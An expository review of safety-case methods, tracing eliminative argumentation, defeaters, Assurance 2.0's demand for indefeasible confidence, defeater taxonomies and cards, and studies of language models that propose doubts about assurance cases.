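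The argument by Millet and colleagues has 509 elements, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters. One claim is that part of the protection system will take less than 100 microseconds to pass on the signal to remove the beams. The researchers listed four kinds of failure that could block or delay this signal and explained how the design deals with each. For example, the collider can run only while it receives a continuous "permit" signal, so a damaged transmission line would cut off the permit and cause the system to remove the beams. Ten of the 105 defeaters exposed risks that the design did not mitigate, and CERN's experts confirmed all ten.

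Viger and colleagues used the same project to measure how much work such a case takes and how useful it is. It took 91.9 days of effort, which they compare with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. They worked from public documents, then asked CERN's experts about the defeaters that those documents did not describe in detail. The experts confirmed all of these and added only a handful. Viger and colleagues conclude that the method has high precision and recall, meaning that most of the doubts it produces are valid and that it misses few.

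The evidence for precision is better than the evidence for recall, because the experts could judge each doubt on the list but had to think of the missing ones themselves to estimate how many there were. That may be difficult after reading a long list of someone else's doubts. Three CERN engineers who had reviewed the argument also co-wrote the study. CERN may already have known about doubts that don't appear in its public documents. QNX, by contrast, learned of problems that its own safety cases had missed.

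The study also did not compare its method with another. Four people who spent 92 days reading about the protection system might have found many of the same weaknesses by other means, especially since Critical Systems Labs had audited parts of it between 2009 and 2012. Many other kinds of analysis would also cost little relative to the collider.

The team did find a practical use for counting doubts. Its members tracked how quickly they were adding new defeaters, and used the rate to judge when they understood the system well enough to ask CERN's experts probing questions. The rate measured their progress, not confidence in the system. In *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)*, Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023) considered also using the method to identify performance indicators for the same system.

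Doubts can also come from experience. *The Safety Case as a Process Driver* (Hobbs, 2024) describes a Canadian flight school whose student pilots taxi, fly and refuel aircraft by themselves. The school wrote a safety case to argue that its processes were adequately safe, then treated incident reports as defeaters. If a student spills fuel, the report becomes a challenge to the claim that the refuelling procedure is safe, and someone has to answer it. The school can therefore learn of dangers it did not foresee when it wrote the case, but only after something has gone wrong.

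Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert (2024), in *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case*, recommend starting a safety case early enough to influence the design. They report seeing the benefits in the automotive, aerospace, energy, nuclear and rail industries, and think this approach works especially well with eliminative argumentation. If an engineer discovers a doubt just before certification, changing the design will cost much more than it would have while the design was still on paper, and she will be more tempted to explain the doubt away.

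These accounts come from a small group of people who use, sell or invented the method, and several of them have written papers together. A company that tried it and found nothing would have had little reason to publish. The rival methods may be no better supported, though. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost.

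### From counting doubts to judging them

A decade later, John Goodenough and Charles Weinstock, two of the three researchers who had introduced the method, returned to it with Diemert and Joyce in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert et al., 2023). They write that arguments which try to prove a system safe directly are subject to confirmation bias, and give the Nimrod as their example.

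Goodenough and colleagues did not use this argument in 2013, and the new emphasis on bias may have come from the engineers who used the method. Hobbs cited the Nimrod in his 2019 paper and mentioned that QNX had discussed its work with Goodenough and Weinstock.

Diemert and colleagues do not claim that listing doubts is enough to overcome confirmation bias. They write that an author who lists doubts has to ask whether she has identified them all, instead of whether the lower claims fully support the top claim. If she wants the system approved, she may be too quick to answer yes to either question.

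Diemert and colleagues give the example of an analysis that lists the ways a component can fail. An engineer may doubt that the list is complete. Her coworkers can reply that experienced people compiled it with a systematic method, which makes a serious omission less likely but does not rule one out. Diemert and colleagues would record what remains as a residual doubt and tell the people responsible for the system.

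Engineers can rarely remove a doubt completely, so Diemert and colleagues prefer to say that engineers "resolve" it, meaning that they reduce it to an acceptable level. Because a doubt may be only partly resolved, Diemert and colleagues rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high instead of counting the doubts removed. QNX had not relied on a count either, and Hobbs called its version of the method "still not quantitative".

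Their simplest example is a software routine that sorts a list. The doubt is that the routine contains a defect, and they plan to counter it with code inspection records, test results, and a formal proof. The inspection and tests are complete and acceptable, but the proof is not yet available.

The authors write a rule for each combination of evidence. Under the first, the inspection and the tests together give moderate confidence that the routine has no defect. They cannot give high confidence, because neither can establish that a program is free of defects. The second rule raises the confidence level once the proof is available. If the doubt were simply counted as present or gone, the inspection and tests would either add no confidence until the proof was available, or remove the doubt and leave the proof with nothing to add.

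The rules also serve as a plan for gathering evidence. Most safety cases describe the evidence available on a particular day, such as when the company submits the system for approval, but more may arrive later, including data from the system in use. Because the diagram already includes the missing proof, a reader can see what would increase confidence and by how much. Diemert and colleagues call this approach incremental assurance. New evidence can also lower confidence, for instance if a field trial reveals a fault.

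A longer example draws on a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic control system. Controllers give each aircraft a code that identifies it to their software. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software could display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim is that no two aircraft share a code for longer than a tolerable time, and one doubt is that an aircraft may arrive from elsewhere with a code already in use.

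The engineers answer the original doubt partly by arguing that the system detects duplicate codes in time, citing software tests, simulations and past operations. But the simulations may have covered too few situations. The engineers based them on real operations, which gives only low confidence that they covered enough, and an analysis of whether they covered the known hazardous scenarios is not yet available. Under the paper's rules, the engineers therefore can't have high confidence that the system detects duplicates in time, so they can't have high confidence that the original doubt is resolved.

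Averaging scores can hide such a gap, as Graydon and Holloway found, but here a manager can trace the low rating to one missing analysis and decide whether to pay for it. In an argument as large as CERN's, however, confidence in the top claim would rarely rise above low if every rule let a single weak item limit everything above it, so authors have to decide which gaps should count.

The ratings also bring back some of the subjectivity that the count was meant to avoid, because two assessors can disagree about whether tests and an inspection justify moderate confidence. Diemert and colleagues ask authors to give reasons for each rule, and a reader who disagrees can add a defeater against the rule. This makes the judgement easier to challenge, but the researchers did not test whether different assessors would reach the same rating.

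Engineers who used the method still considered measuring confidence in numbers. In 2019 QNX was exploring whether it could assign numbers to its confidence in each piece of evidence and to the relative weight of different parts of an argument. Hobbs and colleagues later returned to Bayesian figures to find the weak points of a case. Diemert acknowledges that little is known about how widely practitioners have adopted any method of assessing confidence.

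Diemert and colleagues also left open how much residual doubt about a piece of evidence should lower its rating. They considered requiring that no doubt remain, but rejected this as impractical because real systems almost always have some doubts that nobody can resolve.

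## 2020 to 2024: Assurance 2.0 and the demand for indefeasible confidence

Engineers who argue from doubts have to decide when to stop, and Diemert and colleagues left open how much doubt may remain. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, had already begun developing a stricter answer. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) separated the evidence in a case from the reasoning built on it. He wanted assessors to judge the evidence by how well it justifies belief, and the reasoning by ordinary logic. At a workshop in 2016 he added a test for the whole case from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Belief in the top claim should be indefeasible, meaning that no further true information would overturn it.

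In 2020 Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of the British safety consultancy Adelard, published *Assurance 2.0*, a manifesto for a framework built around this test. They ask engineers for a positive argument that the system is safe and a recorded search for reasons to doubt that argument.

### Why a true and well-supported belief is not enough

Rushby explains the test with an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet few people would say she knows the time. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and many gave up the simple version of this definition after Edmund Gettier published two similar counterexamples in 1963.

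An engineer can be in Alice's position. Suppose she tests version 5 of a program, but the factory installs version 6 by mistake, and version 6 happens to have no faults. Her belief that the installed program is sound is true, and she has test results to support it. But she would have to withdraw her argument if she learned about the mistake, so her belief was defeasible all along.

Misleading information can also overturn a good argument. In another example Rushby borrows, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says he is away and his identical twin was in the library. Her statement would be a good reason to doubt the witness, except that she has dementia and Tom has no twin. Philosophers therefore amended the test to require that no *undefeated* defeater exists, and have since argued about how to stop the regress of defeaters of defeaters.

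Rushby does not pursue the philosophical debate further, because assessors cannot check whether a claim is true separately from the reasons for believing it. He asks that they be so sure they have dealt with all doubts that no new information would change their evaluation or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any" that would. In slides, Rushby (2017) paraphrases the idea as "what you don't know can't hurt you".

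The qualification about imagination weakens the test considerably, because the result then depends on what the assessors can imagine rather than on whether such information exists. People who believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" might have passed this weaker test simply because they had not thought hard about fuel and hot ducts.

### Closing the gaps in the reasoning

To meet his test, Rushby requires each step between claims to be deductive, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are. If the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the higher one, a defeater could still make it false even when they are true. In the slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby objects that such arguments have "gaps of unknown size".

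Many plausible steps fail this requirement. For example, an aeroplane may still be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. A step that meets the requirement could concern a system that has to respond within 10 milliseconds and has three parts that run one after another. If the parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and the connections between them add at most 1 millisecond in total, the system will always respond in time.

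The small case about hazards A and B does not meet the requirement, because there may be a third hazard. Assurance 2.0 would add the missing premise as a side-claim that A and B are the only hazards and that the designers have considered them both separately and together. The conclusion then follows logically. The author still has to support the side-claim, for instance with evidence that a competent team used an accepted method of hazard analysis.

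Bloomfield and Rushby also restrict authors to five types of step, which they call blocks. A decomposition block divides a claim into parts, and a concretion block makes a vague claim precise. A substitution block carries a claim from one description of the system to another, such as from the source code to the program that runs. The other two are for calculations and evidence. Each type has its own conditions, which the author uses to identify the side-claims to consider. The manifesto still permits a step that is not deductive "if absolutely necessary".

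Evidence can never be deductive, since no set of tests proves that a program is correct. Rushby instead asks whether the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite, the counterclaim. One measure he recommends, where E is the evidence, C the claim and ¬C the counterclaim, is

(P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)) ÷ (P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)).

Suppose sound programs pass a test 99% of the time and faulty programs pass it 90% of the time. A pass then scores (0.99 − 0.90) ÷ (0.99 + 0.90), or about 0.05. If faulty programs passed only 10% of the time, a pass would score about 0.82. A pass supports the claim that the program is sound in both cases, but in the first case a faulty program would probably have passed too. Wason's participants had the same problem when they proposed only numbers that fitted their guess.

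Rushby concedes that credible figures for such a calculation are hard to find, and he expects skilled people to judge most evidence without calculating. He still thinks working through numerical examples can improve their judgement.

Rushby also distinguishes doubts about the amount of evidence from doubts about whether it is evidence at all. Testing always leaves some cases untried, and engineers can manage this "graduated" doubt by testing more or adding another type of analysis. But if they tested the wrong version, the results have no value however many tests they ran. He calls this a "noetic" defeater and requires engineers to eliminate it. Goodenough and colleagues counted both types of doubt equally.

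### Soundness before probability

Bloomfield and Rushby examine a case from four perspectives: whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, what defeaters people have raised, and how much risk the remaining doubts carry. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they had grouped soundness and probability together as the positive perspective. In both versions, they deny that one measurement can express confidence.

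Bloomfield and Rushby attach probabilities to an argument only after it has been judged valid and sound. An argument is valid if its steps fit together and every branch ends in evidence, a justified assumption or a doubt that its authors have accepted. It is sound if people who examine it also agree that each step is deductive and that the evidence is strong enough.

This order avoids some of the absurd results that Graydon and Holloway found in other techniques. In one of their examples, a case with 21 hazards kept a respectable average score even though the proof for hazard 20 was worthless. An assessor using Assurance 2.0 who knew the proof was worthless would judge the claim about hazard 20 unsupported. The top claim would then be unsupported too, so she would not calculate a final probability.

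An argument judged sound can still leave some uncertainty, because the people who judged it may be mistaken. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby offered two ways to estimate this uncertainty. One multiplies the confidence in the lower claims. The more cautious one adds the doubts, so a side-claim with 1% doubt and two lower claims with 2% doubt each leave at most 5% doubt about the higher claim. With twenty lower claims at 5% doubt each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the calculation no longer guarantees any confidence in the higher claim.

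Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, in both calculations, deleting a branch of the argument raises the final confidence, because there is less to doubt. They replied that deleting a necessary branch would leave a gap in the step above, which the author would have to repair. But in a note added in August 2025, they stopped recommending either calculation for general use. Their replacement takes account of why the lower claims support the higher one. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they report that it withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is an improvement, but Graydon and Holloway had also asked for evidence that ordinary analysts get trustworthy results.

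Rushby has a particular use in mind for a probability of this kind. Let *p* be the probability that a program has no faults, and *q* the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have faults. The probability that it survives *n* flights without failing is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

The first term does not shrink as *n* grows. If *p* is 0.9, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, even over a billion flights. Testing alone could not establish this. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating the failure rate required of an airliner would take about 115,000 years of continuous operation. The formula explains why Rushby wants an argument that the program has no faults, even though he can never be certain that it has none.

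### The life of a defeater

People can raise defeaters against any part of an Assurance 2.0 case while they write or review it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, illustrate this with an electrician who has installed a new light. The top claim is that the light is OK. Below it are three claims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK, and a side-claim that these are the only things to consider. Suppose all of these claims have good support.

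A reviewer who suspects that the three claims are not enough attaches a red oval to the side-claim. He may write in it only that something seems to be missing, without yet giving a reason. The software immediately marks the side-claim as unsupported, along with the top claim that depends on it. The plausibility of the doubt does not affect this result, because the reviewer has already judged that the doubt matters.

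The reviewer or the author then develops the doubt into a separate argument, called a subcase. Here the doubt is that the light may work today but fail soon, because the bulb wears out, the switch breaks or the wiring deteriorates. Any one of these would sustain the defeater, so the author joins them with "or", whereas the main argument joins its claims about the bulb, switch and wiring with "and" because the light needs all three.

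The author next uses her own defeater to attack the subcase's claim that the bulb will soon wear out. She knows that the building uses only long-life bulbs, so she argues that this bulb has a long life and gives as evidence that it is an LED. In a building with ordinary bulbs, the evidence could instead be a label guaranteeing 10,000 hours. This second defeater succeeds, and the claim it attacks becomes false.

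The original defeater is still open because nobody has yet investigated whether the switch or the wiring will last, so the claims above it, including the top claim, are still unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the reviewer raised a valid concern. The author should revise the main argument to say that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time, and support both parts. She can then mark the defeater as addressed, and the software will treat it as a comment.

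A defeater has the following effects on the claim it attacks, and through it on the claims above:

| State of the defeater | Effect on the claim | What the authors have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raised but not resolved | The claim becomes unsupported | Investigate the doubt |
| Refuted | The claim stands as if nobody had raised the doubt | Nothing more, though they can keep the record |
| Sustained | The claim becomes unsupported | Change the argument, and perhaps the system |
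| Accepted as a residual doubt | The claim stands as if nobody had raised the doubt | Justify why the risk is tolerable |

A sustained defeater usually makes a claim unsupported rather than false, because the claim may be true for some other reason. Suppose an author argues that a reactor has enough cooling water because pumps A and B both work. If pump A is broken, her argument fails, but pump B may provide enough water by itself. Concluding from the broken pump that the reactor lacks water would be denying the antecedent, a fallacy that Bloomfield and colleagues designed their rules to avoid.

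They also warn against answering a defeater by merely denying it. If a reviewer writes that the list of faults is incomplete and the author attaches a defeater saying it is complete, the disagreement is still unresolved. The author has to add new information, such as the fact that the bulb is an LED.

GSN now lets authors attach challenges to an argument in much the same way, but the GSN standard leaves experts to decide how far a successful challenge affects the rest of the argument. The Assurance 2.0 rules are mechanical, so an author cannot overlook the effect of one open doubt on the top claim. In May 2024, however, Bloomfield and colleagues' software did not yet implement the rules for refutation.

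### Doubts that the authors accept

Some doubts remain after investigation. A designer may build a system to tolerate two faults because records suggest that this is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to keep such a doubt if they consider how likely it is to matter and how bad the consequences could be.

This is compatible with the demand for indefeasible confidence because Bloomfield and Rushby apply that demand to the decision to accept the case. If the assessors have already considered a third fault and judged the risk tolerable, being told that a third fault is possible gives them no reason to change their decision. A record showing that third faults are common would be new information and might well change it.

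Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four levels. A significant risk is above the threshold for concern and must be eliminated or reduced. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many such risks might exceed it together. Minor risks are manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. For example, people may have to review questions that a software-checking tool can't settle, and ten such judgements might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Risks are negligible if even many of the same kind would not matter, as with a program's warnings about coding style.

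*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation* also requires a written justification for each accepted doubt, but the framework does not set the threshold. As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out, practitioners have to choose thresholds to suit the system and the decision.

Accepting a doubt therefore has the same effect on the top claim as refuting it, and usually takes less work. The Nimrod team came close to accepting a doubt in this way when it gave a "Tolerable" rating. Under Assurance 2.0, it would have had to justify the rating in writing, and a reviewer could have attached a defeater to the justification.

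### Countercases and eliminative argumentation

An author can also build a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. In the lighting example, she would argue that the light is faulty. Bloomfield and colleagues provide an "exact defeater" for this purpose, whose claim is the precise negation of the one it attacks. The claim that the light is OK therefore becomes false if she shows that the light is faulty, and true if she refutes the claim that it is faulty.

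Bloomfield and colleagues would call the reviewer's doubt about the side-claim an exploratory defeater. It prompted the author to improve the argument and then became a comment. An exact defeater remains in the finished case as a step in the argument, because the author reaches her conclusion by refuting it.

An author who wants to use only eliminative argumentation can attach an exact defeater to the top claim and try to refute every reason why the system might be unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "a contrary approach to assurance, favored by some", but their framework supports it and they cite reports of its success on real systems. Authors who dislike the approach can leave out exact defeaters.

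The rules that Bloomfield and colleagues published have a gap if read literally. When an author joins several possible faults with "or", the claim above them becomes true if any fault is real. Otherwise it counts as unsupported rather than false, even if she has refuted every fault. She could therefore show that the bulb, switch and wiring have no faults and still not establish that the light is OK. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that refuting the lower claims can justify marking the higher one false when they are together equivalent to it, but their software does not allow this.

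To close the gap, the author would have to show that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are the only possible sources of a fault, which is the same side-claim that the positive argument needed. Logically, an incomplete list is a problem for both approaches.

Calling the approaches "contrary" also overstates their difference. The keypad map by Goodenough and colleagues has a positive claim at the top, as an Assurance 2.0 case does, and most of its doubts would be exploratory defeaters in Assurance 2.0. The main difference is whether the author starts by explaining why the system is safe or by listing reasons why it might not be.

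Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to start with the explanation because they think justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the designers have dealt with them. They argue that the reasons for a system's safety have to come from its design, and that the assurance case can only set them out. The assessors who decide whether to approve the system need to understand those reasons. A list of several hundred refuted doubts might not help them do so, even if every refutation was correct.

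A positive explanation can also cover dangers that nobody has listed. For example, the Large Hadron Collider should stop if the permit signal is lost, whatever the cause. An author who explains this does not have to think of every way the signal could be lost, but she still has to consider faults that could keep it on when it should be off.

Bloomfield and colleagues are less certain about whether assessors should see the refuted doubts. They quote their colleague Shankar's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". But assessors may want to know that the developers considered other points of view, and may find their own questions already answered. The software therefore lets readers show or hide the defeaters.

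The best argument for the eliminative approach is that it exposes claims nobody has questioned. The Assurance 2.0 software assumes that every step is sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered asking reviewers to tick a box for each step they approved, but preferred defeaters because a defeater can record the reason for disagreement. As a result, a complete argument that nobody has examined looks the same in the diagram as one that reviewers examined closely and found no fault with. The method of Goodenough and colleagues requires an author to write down doubts about each claim before taking credit for any evidence, so a claim with no recorded doubts stands out.

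Leveson's criticism of safety cases supports the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby tell developers to look vigorously for doubts as they write, but someone who has just finished an explanation may not be the best person to attack it. The BlackBerry QNX result is encouraging, but there was no control group. Nobody has published a trial in which similar teams used the two approaches on the same system, so there is little evidence that either finds more faults.

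*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests why a formal place to record doubts might help with either approach. All safety engineers question whether their own arguments are valid, but they often deal with their doubts without writing them down, so later readers cannot tell which doubts they considered.

### The doubts that nobody has thought of

Critics of indefeasibility ask how anyone can know they have thought of everything. Rushby concedes that no one can be sure, but replies that authors can identify where the uncertainty lies and give reasons for thinking they have missed nothing important.

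Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem. The law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature holds only if nothing rigid encases the bar and nobody is hammering one end flat, and the list of conditions has no obvious end. Carl Hempel thought this was a serious problem for scientific theories, but other philosophers rejected his argument. Rushby treats missing conditions like missing hazards. For him, whoever writes an assurance case has to state the conditions it relies on and give evidence that they are sufficient. "This is where we make our stand", Rushby writes, and he expects reviewers to concentrate on that point.

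Moving the doubt this way is useful because someone then has to defend the list. But the new evidence usually concerns the people and methods that produced the list, and nobody can directly measure how many hazards they missed. The questionnaire that could give incompetent engineers top marks relied on the same kind of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby also hope to make assurance cases depend less on what each writer knows. In an example they take from Holloway, a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The case covers Tim's licence, his accident record, his reputation and anything in his life that might affect his driving. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how anyone knows that these four topics are enough. They would have specialists use accident data to study how young men drive, then publish a reusable "theory" of what a case like this should cover. Whoever wrote the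 case would then only have to show that the theory applied to Tim.

A theory that many people have examined should have fewer omissions than a list one author made for one case. But anything it does omit will be missing from every case that uses it.

Rushby would also base new cases on methods with a good record. According to him, no airliner has suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software approved at the strictest level of DO-178C, the main guidelines for aviation software. He says the Boeing 737 Max crashes are no exception because, as far as anyone knows, the software involved met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. This record supports the claim that such software does what its specification says, but not the broader claim that engineers have thought of every danger, which the 737 Max gives reason to doubt.

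Rushby relies mainly on reviewers with different points of view to find what a case's author missed, and he asks them to search for defeaters. In one of his examples, a reviewer challenges the statement that all men are mortal by citing a CD called "The Immortal James Brown", and the author replies that James Brown is dead. Rushby expects a good case to already contain the answers to most objections, so that authors can dismiss weak ones quickly. This also addresses the complaint that reviewers could raise objections forever.

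Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors finish with a "sentencing statement" explaining how they understand the system, what they think of the case, and why they accept or reject it. Such a statement would be hard to write without reading the case.

None of this makes a case strictly indefeasible, and Rushby's figures leave substantial room for something the assessors missed. He interprets 90% confidence to mean that if ten systems passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. He also thinks the approach depends on being able to know and list the possible situations in advance. In his view, this is possible for conventional airliners, whose designers can make cautious choices to keep them predictable, but much harder for self-driving cars on busy roads.

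In practice, the test assessors can apply is that "we cannot imagine any" further doubt, and its value depends on how hard they have tried to imagine one. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that engineers still needed to evaluate the best ways to raise and manage defeaters. The rules for defeaters apply only after someone has raised a doubt, and Bloomfield and colleagues left methods of searching for doubts to a separate report.

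## 2024 to 2026: how to find the doubts that nobody has raised

An engineer can remove every doubt she lists about a safety case and still leave one out, either because she never thought of it or because she couldn't answer it and wanted the case to pass. The finished diagram looks the same either way. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee engineers will identify every relevant defeater. Researchers have since tried to improve the search with a list of common kinds of doubt, a standard form for recording each doubt, and language models that propose new ones.

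### A taxonomy of defeaters

For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments. They excluded the many papers that contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. After adding arguments from their own work on small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently labelled each defeater, and the team then merged overlapping labels into seven categories. They illustrate each category with a drone example.

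| Category | Subject of the doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The reasoning | The author argues that the battery is healthy because it has never had a fault |
| Contextual | The conditions of use | The pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take |
| Evidence validity | The tests and data | The wind tests did not include turbulent winds |
| Requirements | What the designers set out to build | The self-checks do not cover the communications system |
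| Structural | The design | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Deliberate attack | Someone jams the communications system |
| Uncertainty | Missing knowledge or chance | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

Going through the categories one at a time gives a reviewer a reason to look at parts of a case that seem sound. One category, structural defeaters, includes faults that spread because parts of a system depend on one another. A reviewer of the Nimrod safety case who reached that category might have asked how the refuelling equipment affected the hot duct, although no general list could have replaced the crews' knowledge of the aircraft.

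The uncertainty category also includes "unknown unknowns", such as an unforeseen phenomenon that causes the drone to misidentify obstacles. An engineer could raise this doubt against almost any claim about any system, and it would not help her decide where to look.

Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may limit engineers' creativity, and that a list drawn from past papers may reinforce familiar doubts at the expense of new ones. They applied the taxonomy to a case they were writing themselves, for a system that decides whether drones may fly, and left validation with users to later work. Their trial therefore doesn't show whether the list helps engineers find more faults.

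### Defeater Cards

The same group turned to record-keeping in *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). They drew 16 requirements for documenting defeaters from 46 papers and designed a card to meet them. Each card has a reference number, a date, a version and a status such as "open" or "mitigated", followed by six questions:

- **What** is the doubt, which claim or evidence does it affect, and how did it come to light?
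- **Why** does it matter, what does it assume, and how serious is it?
- **Who** raised or reviewed it, with what expertise, and which software did they use?
- **When** does it arise, and how often?
- **Where** in the system does it apply, and under what operating conditions?
- **How** will engineers monitor or reduce the problem, how reliable is their answer, and what risk remains?

An author who dismisses a doubt has to record her reasons under "why" on the card, so that a reviewer can check them. Without them, the reviewer cannot tell whether someone investigated the doubt or merely found it inconvenient. The reasons also show when to reopen the question. Suppose an engineer dismisses a doubt about a valve because nobody has reported a leak. If someone later reports one, her colleagues can see that her reason no longer holds, even if she has left the company.

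One example card concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The claim is that its collision-avoidance system reliably identifies nearby hazards in the air, using radio position signals, radar and cameras. The doubt is that the system can alternate between "avoid" and "ignore" when these sensors disagree. According to the card, the safety argument treated the combination of sensors as extra protection, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors. Littlewood and Wright had found a similar weakness in safety arguments whose two lines of support could share a mistake.

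The card also includes a proposed remedy that a reader can check, which the original one-line doubt did not. It lists radar clutter as one cause of the disagreement, but the remedy is to stop the camera from pointing towards the sun, which would not affect the radar.

Gohar and colleagues warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more rigorous than it is. They call it "defeater hacking" when an author deliberately omits, misclassifies or selects doubts to create this impression, and they accept that the cards do not prevent it. An author could fill in twenty cards about trivial doubts and leave out the one that matters. They suggest formal criteria for completeness, software that extracts doubts from logs and records of failures, and third-party assessment. Failure records are promising because the author doesn't choose what they contain, but they cover only what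 has already gone wrong.

The researchers evaluated the card format in two case studies, one on the drone and one on a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out logical operations. They also published twelve more cards covering seven systems. The case studies show that the format fits very different technologies. The researchers did not measure whether people who use the cards find more faults, and left user studies to future work. They also concede that thorough documentation takes a lot of time that engineers could otherwise spend looking for more doubts.

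### Doubts proposed by language models

A language model can suggest doubts in seconds and has no stake in the system's approval. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the notation of eliminative argumentation. The team asked it 22 questions, such as what types of defeater exist, and had it write sample claims with defeaters against them. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, which the team compared to an A at many universities. But defining an undercutting defeater correctly does not show that a model can find one in the safety case for a chemical reactor.

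The team then tested the model on real cases in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*. They took eight fragments of the Large Hadron Collider argument and one of the Canadian air traffic control argument, gave the model the claims without the original doubts, and prompted it to generate doubts. In some runs they added information about the system, or a worked example in which a defective bulb casts doubt on the claim that a light turns on. Two assessors rated how reasonable the generated doubts were, and software measured how close in meaning they were to the original ones.

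| Added to the basic instructions | Average rating (1 = totally reasonable, 5 = unreasonable) | Similarity to the original doubts (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.72 | 0.63 |
| One worked example | 2.94 | 0.64 |
| Information about the system | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| Both | 3.89 | 0.60 |

The best rating was only "moderately reasonable". When the model had the worked example, adding information about the system made the rating worse. This is surprising, because finding a real fault usually requires knowledge of the system, but nine fragments from two systems are too few to explain it. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo may have seen the published cases during training.

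The similarity scores were a poor guide to quality. They were almost identical in the first two rows, although the assessors considered most of the doubts in the first row unreasonable. A model also scores higher for repeating what the original authors had already thought of, and its score could fall if it found a serious fault that they had missed.

Another group, at the University of Toronto and Critical Systems Labs, had more encouraging results. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reports that three reviewers assessed 171 doubts generated by a language model. About 52% gave concrete information about what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Only about 5% had irreparable errors, such as complete irrelevance or incoherence.

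In a separate study, eight practitioners used the model while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of the doubts it generated to the cases. They judged these doubts worth considering, but any of them may turn out to expose no fault. About 23% of the doubts came only from the people and about 30% only from the model, which suggests that people and models miss different things. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after they had made a first attempt. Critical Systems Labs has since added the feature to its Socrates program.

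Viger argues that a model's mistakes are relatively harmless here because they create false doubt, which makes engineers too cautious, rather than false confidence. This is reasonable for a single doubt that an engineer reviews. A long list is riskier because language models make defeater hacking very easy. An author could generate two hundred doubts, answer the easy ones and present the result as a thorough search.

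Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, cite a 2025 criticism by Graydon, who found that some of the work that uses models to find doubts redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions rather than flaws in logic. They take his finding to suggest that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. The point applies to the taxonomy too, since engineers should find a transmitter without a backup when they analyse how the drone could fail, whether or not anyone writes a safety case.

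### Quantity, relevance and novelty

Suppose a model proposes 200 doubts about a braking system. Engineers find 40 of them relevant, but they had already written down 38 of those, so only two are new. A colleague proposes ten doubts, of which eight are relevant, and four of those are new. The model produced twenty times as many doubts as the colleague but half as many useful additions, and the engineers had to read and reject 160 irrelevant ones.

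Relevance is hard to measure because experts disagree about it. Rohlinger and colleagues re-examined two human reviewers' ratings of the doubts that the Toronto group had used GPT-4 to generate about the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. The reviewers had scored each doubt from 0 to 2 on how well it identified the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. For the reasons in the cruise control case, they agreed on 42 of 75 doubts, or 56%. If each had assigned the same mix of scores at random, they would have agreed on about 57%. Across both systems and all three questions, their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to moderate (a Cohen's kappa of −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

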